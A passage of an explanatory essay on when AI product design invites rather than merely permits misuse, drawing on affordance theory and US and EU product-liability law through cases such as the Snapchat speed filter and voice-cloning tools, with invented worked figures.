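# When AI product design invites misuse and when it only permits it

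## What separates inviting misuse from permitting it

People can use almost any capable product to do harm. Someone can wound a person with a kitchen knife or forge a document with a colour printer, yet few people hold the maker responsible for either. They are more likely to blame the maker when the product or its marketing draws people towards the harm, for example through a ready-made template for the false document or an advertisement that hints at forgery. Courts, regulators and design researchers have developed several tests for deciding when a maker has gone from permitting misuse to inviting it. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises the question in a new way because companies can put one model behind many different interfaces, and the interface may affect what people do with the model.

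"Misuse" here means use of a product that harms the user or someone else and that the maker does not officially intend. The definition includes "officially" because a maker's conduct can differ from its stated rules. For example, the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), addressed to attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission, alleges that the voice-software company Speechify forbids deceptive voice clones in its terms of service but promoted a "Barack Obama voice simulator" on its blog for uses such as pranks. If someone uses that voice to deceive a listener and causes harm, that is misuse under this definition, whatever the company privately hoped for.

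Some misuse hurts people other than the user. *Statement of Justin Brookman* (Brookman, 2025), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on behalf of the non-profit product tester Consumer Reports, describes scammers who clone a relative's voice and phone the family for money. After such a call, one Consumer Reports member went to the bank for $5,000 and did not believe the teller who said it was a scam. Misuse can also hurt the user. *From Dolls to Downloads* (Johnson, 2025), a survey of product-liability suits against technology companies, describes a case in which two boys died in a high-speed car crash while using a Snapchat speed filter that many users believed rewarded speeds above 100 miles per hour.

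The maker's defence depends on the kind of misuse. When users hurt themselves, the maker can point to their choice or to a warning they ignored. When a scammer clones a stranger's voice, the stranger never used the product, and so made no choice and saw no warning. The maker then points to the scammer, a second wrongdoer who used the product to cause the injury. Some conduct involves both kinds of misuse, as when a speeding driver endangers passengers and other traffic.

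### From affordances to invitations

Design researchers use the word "affordance" for what an object makes possible. The psychologist James J. Gibson set out the idea in a 1979 book on visual perception, using it to mean an opportunity for action that an environment offers an organism. An apple affords eating to most humans but not to cats, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains, and it still affords eating when nobody is hungry. Gestalt psychologists had earlier described a felt pull to action, but Gibson's affordances exert no pull. According to *Affordances can invite behavior*, he saw the environment as a set of possibilities rather than a collection of causes that push the animal around. An affordance in this sense is close to mere permission to act.

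Norman (2008), in *Signifiers, Not Affordances*, recalls that when he brought the term "affordance" into design in 1988, he meant only affordances that people can perceive. Gibson's affordances exist whether or not anyone can perceive them. Software that can imitate any voice therefore affords fraud in Gibson's sense from the day of its release, but in Norman's sense it does so only for people who can see that the fraud would work, and a designer can make that easier or harder to see. Withagen (2023), in *The Field of Invitations*, argues for a fairly sharp distinction between affordances and invitations, on the ground that psychologists need both concepts to understand some behaviour.

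The sociologist Jenny Davis turned the concept of affordance into a scale. In a 2015 essay on The Society Pages, she credited the idea to a student who had noticed that a wooden fence and a perimeter rope both signal people to keep out, but the fence does so more forcefully. Davis proposed four verbs for such differences: request, demand, allow and encourage. *Theorizing Affordances* (Davis and Chouinard, 2016) added "discourage" and "refuse". The verbs are figures of speech for how strongly a design pushes. The table applies them to voice-cloning software.

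| Mechanism | What the design does | Example in a voice-cloning app |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Pushes the user towards an action, with an easy way round it | A pop-up suggests a voice to try, and the user can close it |
| Demand | Makes use of the product conditional on the action | The app stays locked until the user ticks a box |
| Encourage | Makes an action easy and appealing compared with the alternatives | A menu puts a politician's voice one tap away |
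| Allow | Leaves the action open without pressure either way | Any audio clip that the user uploads will work |
| Discourage | Makes the action harder or less attractive | A warning and a delay come before each new clone |
| Refuse | Blocks the action | The app rejects a clip that lacks a consent statement |

"Permit" corresponds to "allow" on this scale, and "invite" covers "request" and "encourage". Davis drew nearly the same line in 2015. A Keurig coffee machine, she wrote, allows its owner to run water through one capsule twice, "though the technological artifact does not invite the user to do so". Her first definition of "allow" also covered designs that permit an act with disapproval. In her 2020 book, as Kozlowska (2021) summarises it in *How Artifacts Afford*, "allow" is neutral, and "discourage" and "refuse" describe designs that resist an act. A design therefore stays at or very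 near "allow" if its terms of service forbid fraud but nothing in the software backs up the ban.

The same feature can sit at different points on the scale for different people. Davis told Laddapong (2021), in *Jenny L. Davis on her book, How Artifacts Afford*, that how strongly a feature pushes someone depends on what they know about the technology, how skilled they are at operating it, and how far their culture and institutions support their use of it. For example, a check that stops a novice may only slow an expert. This variation makes the scale realistic but hard to apply, and one reader of the 2015 essay asked in the comments whether any objective standard could place an affordance in one category rather than another. The essay contains no such standard, but its definition of "encourage" hints at one, because it compares one line of action with the alternatives, and researchers can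 measure that comparison.

### The steering effect

Let D be a design and b(D) the rate of misuse under it, for example the number of fraudulent recordings per 10,000 that users make. Let N be the neutral version of the product: a version with the same lawful capability but without the feature that, according to the critic, draws users to misuse. The steering effect of D is then

b(D) − b(N).

A design that only permits misuse has b(D) above zero and a steering effect of zero. People misuse the product, but they would do so just as often without the disputed feature. A design invites misuse when its steering effect is positive. When the effect is negative, the design leads to less misuse than the neutral version.

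The comparison works only if similar people use both versions. Suppose a feature attracts practised scammers who would otherwise have used a rival product. The rate b(D) rises, although no one behaves worse than before and total fraud may be unchanged. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning people to designs at random, as some have done in experiments on manipulative interfaces. Sales figures and complaint counts from competing products are still subject to it, because people were not randomly assigned to those products.

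Three imaginary voice-cloning apps illustrate the definition. All run the same model and serve the lawful purposes Brookman lists for the technology, such as audio editing, film dubbing and narration.

- The open app clones any voice that a user uploads.
- The menu app does the same, and adds a menu of named public figures and a ready-written script in which a relative in trouble asks for money.
- The consent app clones a voice only after the speaker has recorded a statement of consent.

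Real products partly resemble each of these. Consumer Reports researchers tried to clone a colleague's voice from public audio with six commercial tools, and published the results in March 2025. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only asked them to tick a box or similarly declare that they had the right to clone the voice, which makes these tools similar to the open app. Descript and Resemble AI required the customer to speak a specific phrase first, as the consent app does. The menu of public figures has a partial counterpart in the Obama simulator, which the Consumer Federation of America says appeared in Speechify as "Mr. President". The federation's testers wrote or pasted in their own scam scripts, including one in which a weeping grandchild needs $5,000 for bail, and report that the software read all of them aloud. The federation does not allege that Speechify supplied any scripts.

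A consent check can also be weaker than it looks. Descript required customers to read and record a consent statement, but Consumer Reports noted that users could easily get round it, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). The Consumer Federation of America later tested Speechify, which by then displayed a script for the speaker to read, and reports that the software accepted a recording that did not match the script. On Davis's scale, such a check is a refusal only for people who take it at face value, since it is at most a mild discouragement to anyone who tries to get round it.

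The testers showed what a determined person can do with each tool, which is evidence that b(D) can rise above zero. They did not measure a steering effect, because they did not observe how often ordinary customers commit fraud or whether a different design would change that rate. The federation also alleges encouragement, but bases this claim on marketing, such as an answer on Speechify's website saying that the technology can "clone anyone's voice in seconds". Such a slogan may attract people who want to impersonate others, but how many, if any, is unknown.

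### Where the definition is weak

The result depends on which app is chosen as the neutral version, N. Suppose the menu app has 50 fraudulent recordings per 10,000, the open app has 20 and the consent app has 5. If the open app is N, the menu app has a steering effect of 30 and the open app, by definition, has none. If the consent app is N, the open app has a steering effect of 15. Changing N alone therefore reclassifies the open app from permitting fraud to inviting it.

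Requiring "the same lawful capability" narrows the choice of baseline but doesn't settle it. Someone who has lost the power of speech to illness might want to rebuild their voice from old recordings, and a studio might hold the rights to a dead narrator's voice. The consent app turns both away, so strictly speaking it is not a neutral version of the open app. A critic could reply that such cases are rare, that a maker could handle them by other means, and that a baseline with no safeguards treats carelessness as neutral. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* takes roughly this view when it describes the four tools without a technical consent check as failing to take "basic steps". The critic's point is reasonable as a claim about what makers ought to do, but a missing safeguard is a different complaint from an added lure, and a definition that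 treats them as the same can't separate permitting misuse from inviting it. It is better to keep the open app as N when the dispute is about the menu, and to argue about the missing consent check as a matter of safer alternatives.

Even then, N has to match the precise accusation. The menu app adds both a menu and a scam script, so comparing it with the open app shows only their joint effect. To isolate the script's effect, a researcher would need a version with the menu but no script. The script might matter a great deal when a user already has a convincing voice, and hardly at all otherwise.

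The definition also ignores what the maker intended, which some researchers regard as an advantage. *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces* (Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia, 2024) reviews 27 publications on harmful interface designs in AI systems and classifies designs as harmful without considering designers' intentions. Its reasons are that it focuses on the outcomes of interactions and that intentions are subjective and hard for outsiders to discern. Both reasons are sound for a study of interfaces but less persuasive for deciding who should pay for an injury or be blamed for it.

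A maker might release the open app and tell colleagues in private messages that scammers will be its best customers. If no feature of the app raises fraud above the neutral rate, its steering effect is still zero. Another maker might add the public-figure menu for satirists and history teachers and see fraud go up. The second maker does worse on this measure, though most people would think worse of the first maker's character. The second result is still useful to an honest designer because it shows that the menu needs changing. But the steering effect is not enough to settle moral blame, and courts do not rely on it alone.

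### Four questions and some legal terms

The tests in law and design research address four questions about a product. The first is whether the maker intended people to misuse it. Evidence of that intent decided the US Supreme Court's 2005 *Grokster* case on file-sharing software. The second is whether the maker could have built something safer at an acceptable cost, which is the core of the risk-utility test in product law. The third is what the product is for. Brookman, for instance, contrasts general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT with specialised products whose customers will overwhelmingly use them for illegitimate ends. The fourth is whether the design changes behaviour, which the steering effect measures.

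The open app shows how much the answers can differ. It has no steering effect when it serves as its own baseline, and it has legitimate uses in narration and dubbing. Its maker may have no bad purpose. But two of the six companies in the Consumer Reports study already required a spoken phrase, which suggests that a safer alternative was feasible. The answer on function depends largely on whether one judges the whole product or a single part. The menu app as a whole may serve mostly podcasters, while its "relative in trouble" script has little use outside fraud and the occasional course that teaches people to resist it.

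Most of the legal answers come from tort law, the part of civil law that lets an injured person sue for compensation. To win a negligence claim, the injured person has to show that the maker failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused harm. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product that injures someone has to pay even if it took every reasonable precaution. Johnson gives the example of a bottle of soda that explodes as its buyer puts it in the fridge. She sorts product claims into three groups: manufacturing defects, design defects, and failures to warn of a risk. Complaints about an app's menus and settings usually count as design claims, because every customer receives the same ones.

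Secondary liability is legal responsibility for a wrong that someone else commits. If a scammer uses the menu app to defraud a pensioner, the scammer commits the fraud, and a secondary liability claim against the maker would rest on the maker's part in it. A lawyer may also bring a design-defect claim over the same events, accusing the maker of a wrong of its own in selling an unreasonably dangerous product.

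Many of the best-known rulings on digital products decide a motion to dismiss, in which the defendant asks the court to end the case before anyone has tested the evidence. The judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether the law would then offer a remedy. If the judge denies the motion, the case continues, and the plaintiff must still prove that the design was defective and that it caused the injury. If the judge grants the motion, the ruling can settle a question of law, such as whether a statute shields the defendant, but it does not establish that the product was safe.

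Johnson noted in June 2025 that most of the social media and chatbot rulings she surveyed had only allowed plaintiffs to pursue their claims. In the Snapchat case, the appeals court let the boys' parents sue for negligent design but did not find that the speed filter had made anyone drive faster.

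## Defective design and foreseeable misuse

American courts usually approach design-defect cases through one of two texts from the Restatements, which are summaries of the common law published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. A Restatement isn't binding until a court or legislature adopts it. The older text is section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965), which the vast majority of states have adopted, according to CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a casebook chapter. Under section 402A, a commercial seller is strictly liable for physical harm if it supplies a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer" and the product reaches that person without substantial change.

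The institute's comments on section 402A left little room for claims involving misuse. They measured danger by what an ordinary consumer would expect and treated a product as free of defect if it was safe for normal handling. For instance, a customer who was injured by knocking a bottle against a radiator to remove the cap had no claim. Fischer (1979), writing for Missouri lawyers, explained that misuse normally mattered in these cases because it meant there was no defect.

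Under Section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998), a product is defective in design if it posed foreseeable risks of harm, a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided them, and the omission of that alternative left the product "not reasonably safe". The risk must be foreseeable, regardless of who creates it or how they use the product. The definition does not include what the maker wanted users to do.

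The comments on section 2 make misuse part of this comparison. Judge Fry (2009), in *Chairez v. James Hamilton Constr. Co*, quotes comment p, which describes misuse, modification and alteration as "aspects of the concepts of defect, causation, and plaintiff's fault" rather than separate legal issues. Under the same comment, courts must consider foreseeable misuse when deciding whether the maker should have adopted an alternative design. The comment adds that some conduct is so unreasonable, unusual and costly to avoid that a maker has no duty to design against it.

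### Two tests in Barker v. Lull

In 1978, California's Supreme Court had already combined the consumer's expectations with a comparison of designs. The case began in August 1970, when Ray Barker, filling in for the regular operator of a high-lift loader, tried to lift lumber on sloping ground at a building site. The load seemed to tip, his co-workers shouted at him to jump, and a falling piece of lumber hit him as he scrambled away. His expert said that outriggers, mechanical arms that brace a machine against the ground, would probably have prevented the accident. The maker's experts replied that Barker had misused the loader by running it on steep terrain that called for a crane. The trial judge told the jurors to consider the loader's "intended use", and they found for the maker, ten to two.

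Acting Chief Justice Tobriner (1978), in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co*, reversed the judgment, partly because the instruction should have referred to reasonably foreseeable use. He held that an injured person can establish a design defect in either of two ways:

- Under the consumer-expectations test, the person proves that the product "failed to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect" in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use.
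- Under the risk-utility test, the person proves that the design proximately caused the injury, and the maker then fails to prove that the benefits of the design outweigh its risks.

Tobriner's factors for the risk-utility test were the gravity and likelihood of the danger, the feasibility and cost of a safer alternative, and the alternative's drawbacks for the product and the consumer. He put the burden of proof on the maker because the maker usually holds the technical evidence. Most other states instead require the injured person to offer plausible proof that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or prevented the injury.

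The consumer-expectations test works poorly for misuse by third parties. Buyers of the open voice-cloning app expect it to clone any voice, and it does. A pensioner who answers a call in a grandchild's cloned voice never bought the software and has no expectations about it. Tobriner identified a related weakness, that consumers often have no idea how safe a product could be. In *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations*, Clune (2024) reports that about half the states have dropped or restricted the test in favour of the risk-utility test.

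### Where misuse enters a case

A maker can raise misuse at four points in a lawsuit, and the argument differs at each.

At the duty stage, courts ask whether the maker had to consider this kind of risk at all. The answer commonly depends on whether the risk was foreseeable, which is separate from whether the user behaved sensibly. Adler and Popper (2019), in *The Misuse of Product Misuse*, give the example of someone who trims tall weeds with a power lawn mower. This use is careless and unintended, but any maker should expect it. Courts draw the line unevenly. In Compliance Magazine's *When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?* lists rulings that hurling a beer bottle at a utility pole was unforeseeable but that pouring cologne on a candle to scent it was foreseeable. Courts have gone both ways on youths who rock a vending machine until it falls on them.

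Likely misuse also affects whether a design is defective, because it adds to the risk that a safer design would remove. *Products Liability, Products for Use by Adults, and Injured Children* (Madden, 1994) discusses a Minnesota case about a vaporiser that heated water nearly to boiling. A child tipped it over, though nothing in its design encouraged this, and suffered severe burns. The court held that the maker should have guarded against such an accident, since people bought the device to treat children's colds.

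To prove causation, the injured person has to show that the injury would not have happened without the defect, and that the defect was its "proximate" cause, meaning that the link is close and predictable enough for the law to count. An unforeseeable act by someone else can break the link, in which case lawyers call it a superseding cause. Madden writes that a child's misuse may break the link when neither the look nor the promotion of the product attracted the risky behaviour. He cites a case in which two seven-year-olds took the lid off a petrol container and the petrol ignited. By contrast, In Compliance Magazine lists as foreseeable the case of a baby who drank furniture polish from a bright red container that looked like a soft drink.

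Finally, a maker can argue in its defence that the injured person was at fault for misusing the product. Most states reduce the damages in proportion to that fault. In one case that Adler and Popper cite, a court cut an award because the user of a sauna heater was 35 per cent at fault. This defence is of little use to a maker when someone other than the injured person misused the product. Unforeseeable misuse can defeat the claim altogether, as Keenan, Graham and Berglund (2026) explain in their guide to current US practice in *Product Liability and Safety*.

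### The Snapchat speed filter

The two lawsuits over Snapchat's speed filter show how these points apply when a design allegedly encouraged the misuse. The filter printed the phone's current speed on a photo or video, which the user could share. It had harmless uses, such as recording the speed of a train or plane as a passenger (Goldman, *Snapchat May Have a Duty Not to Design Dangerous Software*).

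On the night of 10 September 2015, Christal McGee was using Snapchat's speed filter when she drove into the back of Wentworth Maynard's car in Georgia at 107 miles per hour, severely injuring him. Maynard and his wife Karen sued both McGee and the app's maker, Snap. They said McGee had told her three passengers that she was trying to reach 100 miles per hour and post it on Snapchat. Snap pointed to its terms of use, which forbade illegal use, and to a pop-up that warned users not to "Snap and drive".

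In the second crash, on 28 May 2017, 17-year-old Jason Davis was driving in Wisconsin with Hunter Morby, also 17, and Landen Brown, 20. Brown opened the filter minutes before the crash. The car reached 123 miles per hour, left the road at about 113 and hit a tree, killing all three. The parents of Morby and Brown sued Snap. According to Judge Wardlaw's opinion in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), they alleged that Snapchat gave users "trophies, streaks, and social recognitions" without telling them how to earn these, and that many users suspected or believed a snap at 100 miles per hour or more would bring a reward. The parents did not need to show that such a reward existed. They alleged that Snap knew or should have known of the belief from news articles, an online petition, at least three earlier accidents and another lawsuit, and that it still left the filter available at dangerous speeds.

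The federal appeals court revived the parents' suit in 2021, holding that it was not barred by Section 230, the US statute that protects online services from liability for other people's posts. The court expressly left open whether the parents had adequately alleged that the filter caused the crash.

A Georgia trial judge dismissed the Maynards' claim against Snap, and an intermediate court agreed in 2020, reasoning that a maker's duty of safe design does not cover people injured by a third party's intentional, wrongful misuse. The state's Supreme Court reversed that ruling five to two in March 2022. In *Maynard v. Snapchat, Inc.*, Justice Colvin held that a maker must use reasonable care in choosing among designs to reduce reasonably foreseeable risks, and that Georgia law has no blanket exception for intentional misuse or for use by a third party, even wrongful use.

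Colvin based the argument on older cases about ordinary products. In one, a woman fell against a ski exerciser that nobody was using, and the court held that she could still bring a design claim. In another, a fertiliser truck without a reversing alarm killed a man while someone else was driving it. In a third, a person fired a paintball gun at the plaintiff's eye, mistakenly believing the safety catch was on, and the court held that both the shooter and the maker could be liable. Under this reasoning, how the product was used still matters, but as evidence about foreseeability, reasonable care and causation.

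The Maynards alleged that Snap knew drivers were using the filter at 100 miles per hour or more as part of "a game", that it designed its products to encourage this, and that it knew of at least one earlier crash. They also cited Snap's warning against using the app while driving as evidence that it had foreseen that use. The court added that Snap could update its software after release, so the Maynards might be able to show that it kept developing the filter after learning how people used it. That point applies to most AI products, because their makers can often monitor how customers use them and quickly change the design.

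Justice Bethel dissented, joined by Justice LaGrua. He accepted most of the majority's account of Georgia law but argued that a maker has to anticipate only "those uses that are lawful". McGee had committed several crimes, and in his view her conduct broke the causal chain as a matter of law. He left aside products designed solely for criminal use. Justice Warren, who agreed with the majority on duty, found the dissent's argument intuitively appealing but "completely devoid of legal authority". The argument would also, awkwardly, allow a claim against a maker that encouraged risky but legal driving but not against one that encouraged speeding.

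The case then went back to the intermediate court, which ruled in January 2023. Presiding Judge Doyle (2023), in *Maynard et al. v. Snapchat, Inc*, held that the Maynards had sufficiently alleged causation. They alleged that McGee said "I want to hit 100" as she accelerated, which linked her driving to the filter. Her wrongdoing did not break the chain of causation at this stage, because a wrongful act that the maker could reasonably have foreseen does not cut off its responsibility.

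Few plaintiffs have evidence like McGee's alleged words, but those words concern only one driver. A steering effect is a difference in rates across many users, whereas a court has to decide why one crash happened. A feature could increase speeding in general but play no part in a particular crash, or it could push one driver over the limit without measurably affecting the rest. Neither Georgia court found the filter defective. Snap had already withdrawn it in June 2021, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers in ABA Journal's *Snapchat may be liable for speed filter used by teen before crash*.

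### Designs that only permit the wrong

Snap relied on cases in which the maker had failed to remove a danger but had not encouraged the misuse. In *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), a driver using FaceTime hit a family's car, and the family argued that Apple should have designed the iPhone to prevent drivers from using FaceTime. A California appeals court rejected the claim, noting that Apple had done nothing to induce the reckless driving. A Michigan court held in 1997 that Honda had no duty to limit the speed of its motorcycles. In 1999, a federal appeals court dismissed a claim that fertiliser makers should have made their product harder to turn into a bomb, holding that the terrorists' misuse was not foreseeable.

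In a part of the opinion that did not win a majority, Colvin reconciled these cases with the *Maynard* ruling by reading most of them as decisions about causation or reasonable care. On that reading, Apple won because its design merely created a condition that made the injury possible. The Maynards alleged that the filter also gave drivers a reason to speed.

The thefts of Hyundai and Kia cars are a harder test of whether a maker can be liable for a design that only permits wrongdoing. The two companies sold millions of cars in the United States, mostly from model years 2011 to 2022, without engine immobilisers, electronic devices that stop a car from starting without its own key. The Highway Loss Data Institute, an insurance research body, found that immobilisers were standard on 96 per cent of other makers' models in 2015 but on only 26 per cent of Hyundai and Kia models. Canada had required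 immobilisers since 2007. TikTok videos then showed teenagers how to start the cars with a USB plug, and by February 2023 the US road-safety regulator had linked the trend to at least 14 crashes and eight deaths.

The cars' only attraction for thieves was that they were easy to steal. Even so, in November 2023 a federal judge in California, James Selna, let a group of cities proceed with claims of negligence and public nuisance (a claim that someone has interfered with the safety of the community at large). The ruling concerned a motion to dismiss, and the cities' claims differ from an injured person's claim for a design defect. But it shows that a missing safeguard can be enough for a lawsuit to survive that stage when the crime is common and the remedy is cheap and familiar. Courts are less receptive when, as in *Modisette*, they see the wrongdoer's choice as the real cause.

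Glock pistols fall between the speed filter and the cars. A criminal can make many of them fire automatically by fitting a coin-sized "switch" to the back of the slide. Chicago sued Glock in 2024, saying that its police had recovered more than 1,100 converted Glocks in two years and that the company could have changed the design. New Jersey and Minnesota also sued that December. Glock answers that it neither makes nor sells the switches, which are illegal, and that the criminal who fits one has altered the pistol.

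US states disagree about when a maker is liable for a product that someone has altered. In *Chairez*, someone had cut away the metal shield over a flywheel on a rock-crushing machine and added a step beside it. The flywheel later broke a worker's leg, and he died of a blood clot. Fry held that the machine's designer could still be liable if it could reasonably have foreseen the changes, and left that question to a jury. In New York, she noted, a maker is not strictly liable after a customer disables a key safety feature, "however foreseeable that modification may have been". Gun makers have further protection under a 2005 federal statute. If someone commits a crime by deliberately firing a gun, the statute treats that act as the sole proximate cause in a design-defect claim. Congress has written something close to Bethel's view into law for one industry. The cities and states therefore rely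 mainly on other claims, such as public nuisance and breach of state laws on gun sales, and a Cook County judge refused to dismiss Chicago's suit.

Whether the pistol invites conversion depends on what it is compared with. Compared with a pistol that shoots just as well but does not accept the switch, the Glock design probably steers users toward conversion. Part of the difference in conversion rates would come from buyers who chose a Glock because they already meant to convert it. Glock could reply that its design predates the wave of switches and that a shape convenient for conversion does not encourage it. California banned the sale of pistols that convert this easily, effective July 2026, and Glock announced a redesigned range in October 2025.

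### A worked calculation

The risk-utility test can be written as a comparison between a design D and a safer alternative A. As before, b(D) is the rate of misuse under D. Let n be the number of recordings that users make in a year, h the average loss from each fraudulent recording, C the yearly cost of the alternative to the maker, and U the value that lawful users lose under it. Leaving out A makes D defective if

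n × [b(D) − b(A)] × h > C + U.

Consider the voice-cloning apps again, with invented numbers throughout. Suppose each app produces a million recordings a year. As before, 50 of every 10,000 recordings are fraudulent on the menu app, 20 on the open app and 5 on the consent app. One fraudulent recording in 50 succeeds and costs its victim $5,000, so h, the average loss per fraudulent recording, is $100.

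Removing the menu and the scam script turns the menu app into the open app. Fraudulent recordings fall by 30 per 10,000, or 3,000 a year, which saves victims $300,000. The change costs $10,000 in engineering and $40,000 in lost convenience for satirists and teachers. Because the savings far exceed the total cost of $50,000, the menu app is defective.

Adding a consent check to the open app would prevent a further 1,500 fraudulent recordings a year, saving $150,000. The check would cost $30,000 to run, and lawful users who cannot record the speaker's consent, such as someone rebuilding a voice lost to illness, would lose $90,000. The total cost of $120,000 is less than the saving, so the open app is also defective, but only by a narrow margin. The table shows how small changes in the assumptions reverse that result.

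| Design and proposed change | Fraud losses avoided | Cost plus lost lawful use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu app, remove menu and script | $300,000 | $50,000 | Defective |
| Open app, add consent check | $150,000 | $120,000 | Defective |
| Same, but lawful users lose $140,000 | $150,000 | $170,000 | Not defective |
| Same as the second row, but the check only cuts fraud to 12 per 10,000 | $80,000 | $120,000 | Not defective |

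The left side of the formula contains b(D) − b(A), which has the same form as the steering effect, b(D) − b(N). However, the neutral version N must keep the same lawful capability, while the alternative A may give some up, as long as the loss is counted in U. The open app can therefore have a steering effect of zero and still be defective.

Real juries rarely do calculations like these, and nobody can easily put a dollar value on a sick person's lost voice. The example also leaves out two legal obstacles. First, Section 402A covers physical harm to people and property, and courts applying product liability law are generally reluctant to compensate someone who has lost only money, as most victims of voice fraud have. Second, a victim would have to show that a consent check would have prevented the particular fraud, and it might not have if the scammer could have switched to a rival app within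 minutes.

### What invitation adds

An injured person's defect claim needs a foreseeable risk and a safer design that was worth adopting, even if the product did not invite misuse. The loader in *Barker* had no feature that drew its operator onto a slope, and the lack of a reversing alarm on the truck did not encourage anyone to reverse into people.

Evidence that a design invited misuse can still help a claim, as *Maynard* shows. The intermediate court had read the Maynards' allegation that Snap encouraged speeding as an attempt to make Snap responsible for controlling McGee. Colvin treated it as evidence on the usual design-defect questions. If a feature rewards speeding, or seems to, its maker can more easily foresee that people will speed. The likelihood of speeding then weighs more heavily in the risk-utility test, and the crash is easier to trace to the design. *In Compliance Magazine*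 makes the same point about marketing that shows people using a product unsafely, and about products so awkward to use that customers alter them.

Evidence of a lure helps a plaintiff most when a third party did the harm on purpose. A user's carelessness rarely breaks the causal chain, so a maker may have to guard against it whether or not the product tempted the user. Courts are divided on whether deliberate wrongdoing breaks the chain, and a plaintiff who can point to a lure has an answer to the argument that defeated the family in *Modisette*. A victim of the menu app could point to the ready-written scam script, while a victim of the open app could point only to the missing check, as the cities could point only to the missing immobiliser.

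### Are makers insurers against crime?

Snap and its supporters objected that almost any product can be intentionally misused in foreseeable ways, so the court's approach would put every maker before a jury and lead to "limitless" liability. On this view, defect law would make companies insurers against other people's crimes.

The calculation shows why that overstates the case. Once the maker has adopted the consent check, 500 fraudulent recordings a year remain and victims still lose $50,000. An insurer would cover that loss, but under the risk-utility test the maker owes nothing for it unless a further safeguard would be worth its cost. Tobriner likewise described his test as "stopping short of making the manufacturer an insurer". Some products have no safer version that would still do the job. A federal court dismissed a claim over hollow-point bullets because expanding on impact was their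 function, and compared them to knives, which have to be dangerous to be useful.

Shared fault also limits the damages a company owes. If a Georgia jury set the Maynards' damages at $1 million and assigned Snap 20 per cent of the fault, Snap would owe $200,000. Goldman replies that even a small share of a large award can be a serious burden.

Goldman's stronger objection is to the cost of reaching a verdict. Foreseeability, reasonable care and causation all depend on facts, so a maker with a good defence may have to litigate for years to prove it. The Maynards filed their complaint in April 2016, and six years later the parties were still arguing over whether the court should dismiss it. Warren, with two other justices, shared the concern about expense but did not think it allowed the court to change the law. Goldman also objects that the court treated the filter like a physical gadget, although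 it helps people communicate, and so did not consider free speech.

The objection has more force for AI than for loaders because the foreseeability test excludes so little misuse. A general-purpose model with millions of users will meet nearly every known kind of misuse, and its maker will often have listed them in its own safety tests. Liability then depends almost entirely on the comparison with a safer design. That comparison can protect a maker, but it requires evidence about how well safeguards work and how much they hinder lawful users, and companies hold most of that evidence.

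### Foreseeable misuse in European law

The European Union has one set of rules that applies before anyone gets hurt and another that covers compensation afterwards. American law has a similar division. Adler and Popper argue that the US Consumer Product Safety Commission should act against a dangerous product even where a careless user would lose in court, because it is easier to change a product's design than people's behavior.

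The EU's AI Act of 2024 takes a preventive approach. Article 3(13) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems", including other AI systems. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to estimate and evaluate the risks that such misuse may create. They must then remove or reduce those risks through design as far as is technically feasible, and control any that remain. As in section 2(b), the provider's duty applies even if it has not encouraged the misuse.

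Inviting a misuse can make it part of a product's "intended purpose", which Article 3(12) defines partly by the provider's promotional materials. A company that advertises a celebrity voice for pranks may therefore make pranks an intended use, even if its terms of service forbid them. Article 9 applies only to systems the Act classifies as high-risk, such as certain systems for recruitment or credit scoring, so it probably wouldn't cover an ordinary voice-cloning app.

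Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 deals with compensation and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly includes software, whereas American courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must take its "reasonably foreseeable use" into account. The directive's preamble extends this to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", and gives lapses of concentration and the behaviour of children as examples. Deliberate fraud does not fit that description well, so a European court might take a narrower view of third-party misuse than Georgia's did.

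But once a claimant has proved a defect, the directive is stricter than Georgia law. Under Article 13, a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce what the maker owes the victim, so in a case like the Maynards' the maker would have to pay the full $1 million and try to recover a share from the driver. The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so the grandparent tricked by a cloned voice into wiring $5,000 could not recover the money under it.

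## When a maker is liable for encouraging users to do wrong

Inducement means taking active steps meant to get others to commit a wrong. An inducement case therefore depends on the maker's intent, whereas a maker can lose a design-defect case even if it hoped nobody would misuse its product. US courts have developed most of the rules on inducement in copyright and patent disputes, where millions of people may commit the direct wrong and nobody can realistically sue them all.

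### From *Ben Hur* to the video recorder

In 1911 the US Supreme Court ruled on a short film of *Ben Hur*, a novel still under copyright. The Kalem Company had hired a man to read the book and write a scenario, filmed performers acting it out, and sold the film to dealers. Theatres showed it to the public. Kalem argued that it had only sold reels of film and that other people had put on the shows.

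Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes agreed that a seller, such as a liquor dealer, is not responsible merely for knowing or supposing that a buyer plans an unlawful use. But Kalem had advertised "the Most Superb Moving Picture Spectacle Ever Produced in America", and Holmes held that the company had "not only expected but invoked by advertisement" the infringing shows. He added that Kalem had made the films especially for that use. The opinion therefore rests on both how the seller promoted the product and what the product was for, two grounds that later courts separated.

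Kalem had also argued that customers could use the films innocently, for private amusement. The law professor Tyler Ochoa recounts in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026) that a lower court replied that this only meant the copyright owners had to prove Kalem promoted the infringing use.

In the Supreme Court case *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984), Universal and Disney wanted Sony held liable for people taping television programmes on its Betamax video recorder, but they had no such advertisement to point to. The justices first voted five to four for the studios. After hearing the case a second time, they ruled five to four for Sony because Justice O'Connor had changed her mind.

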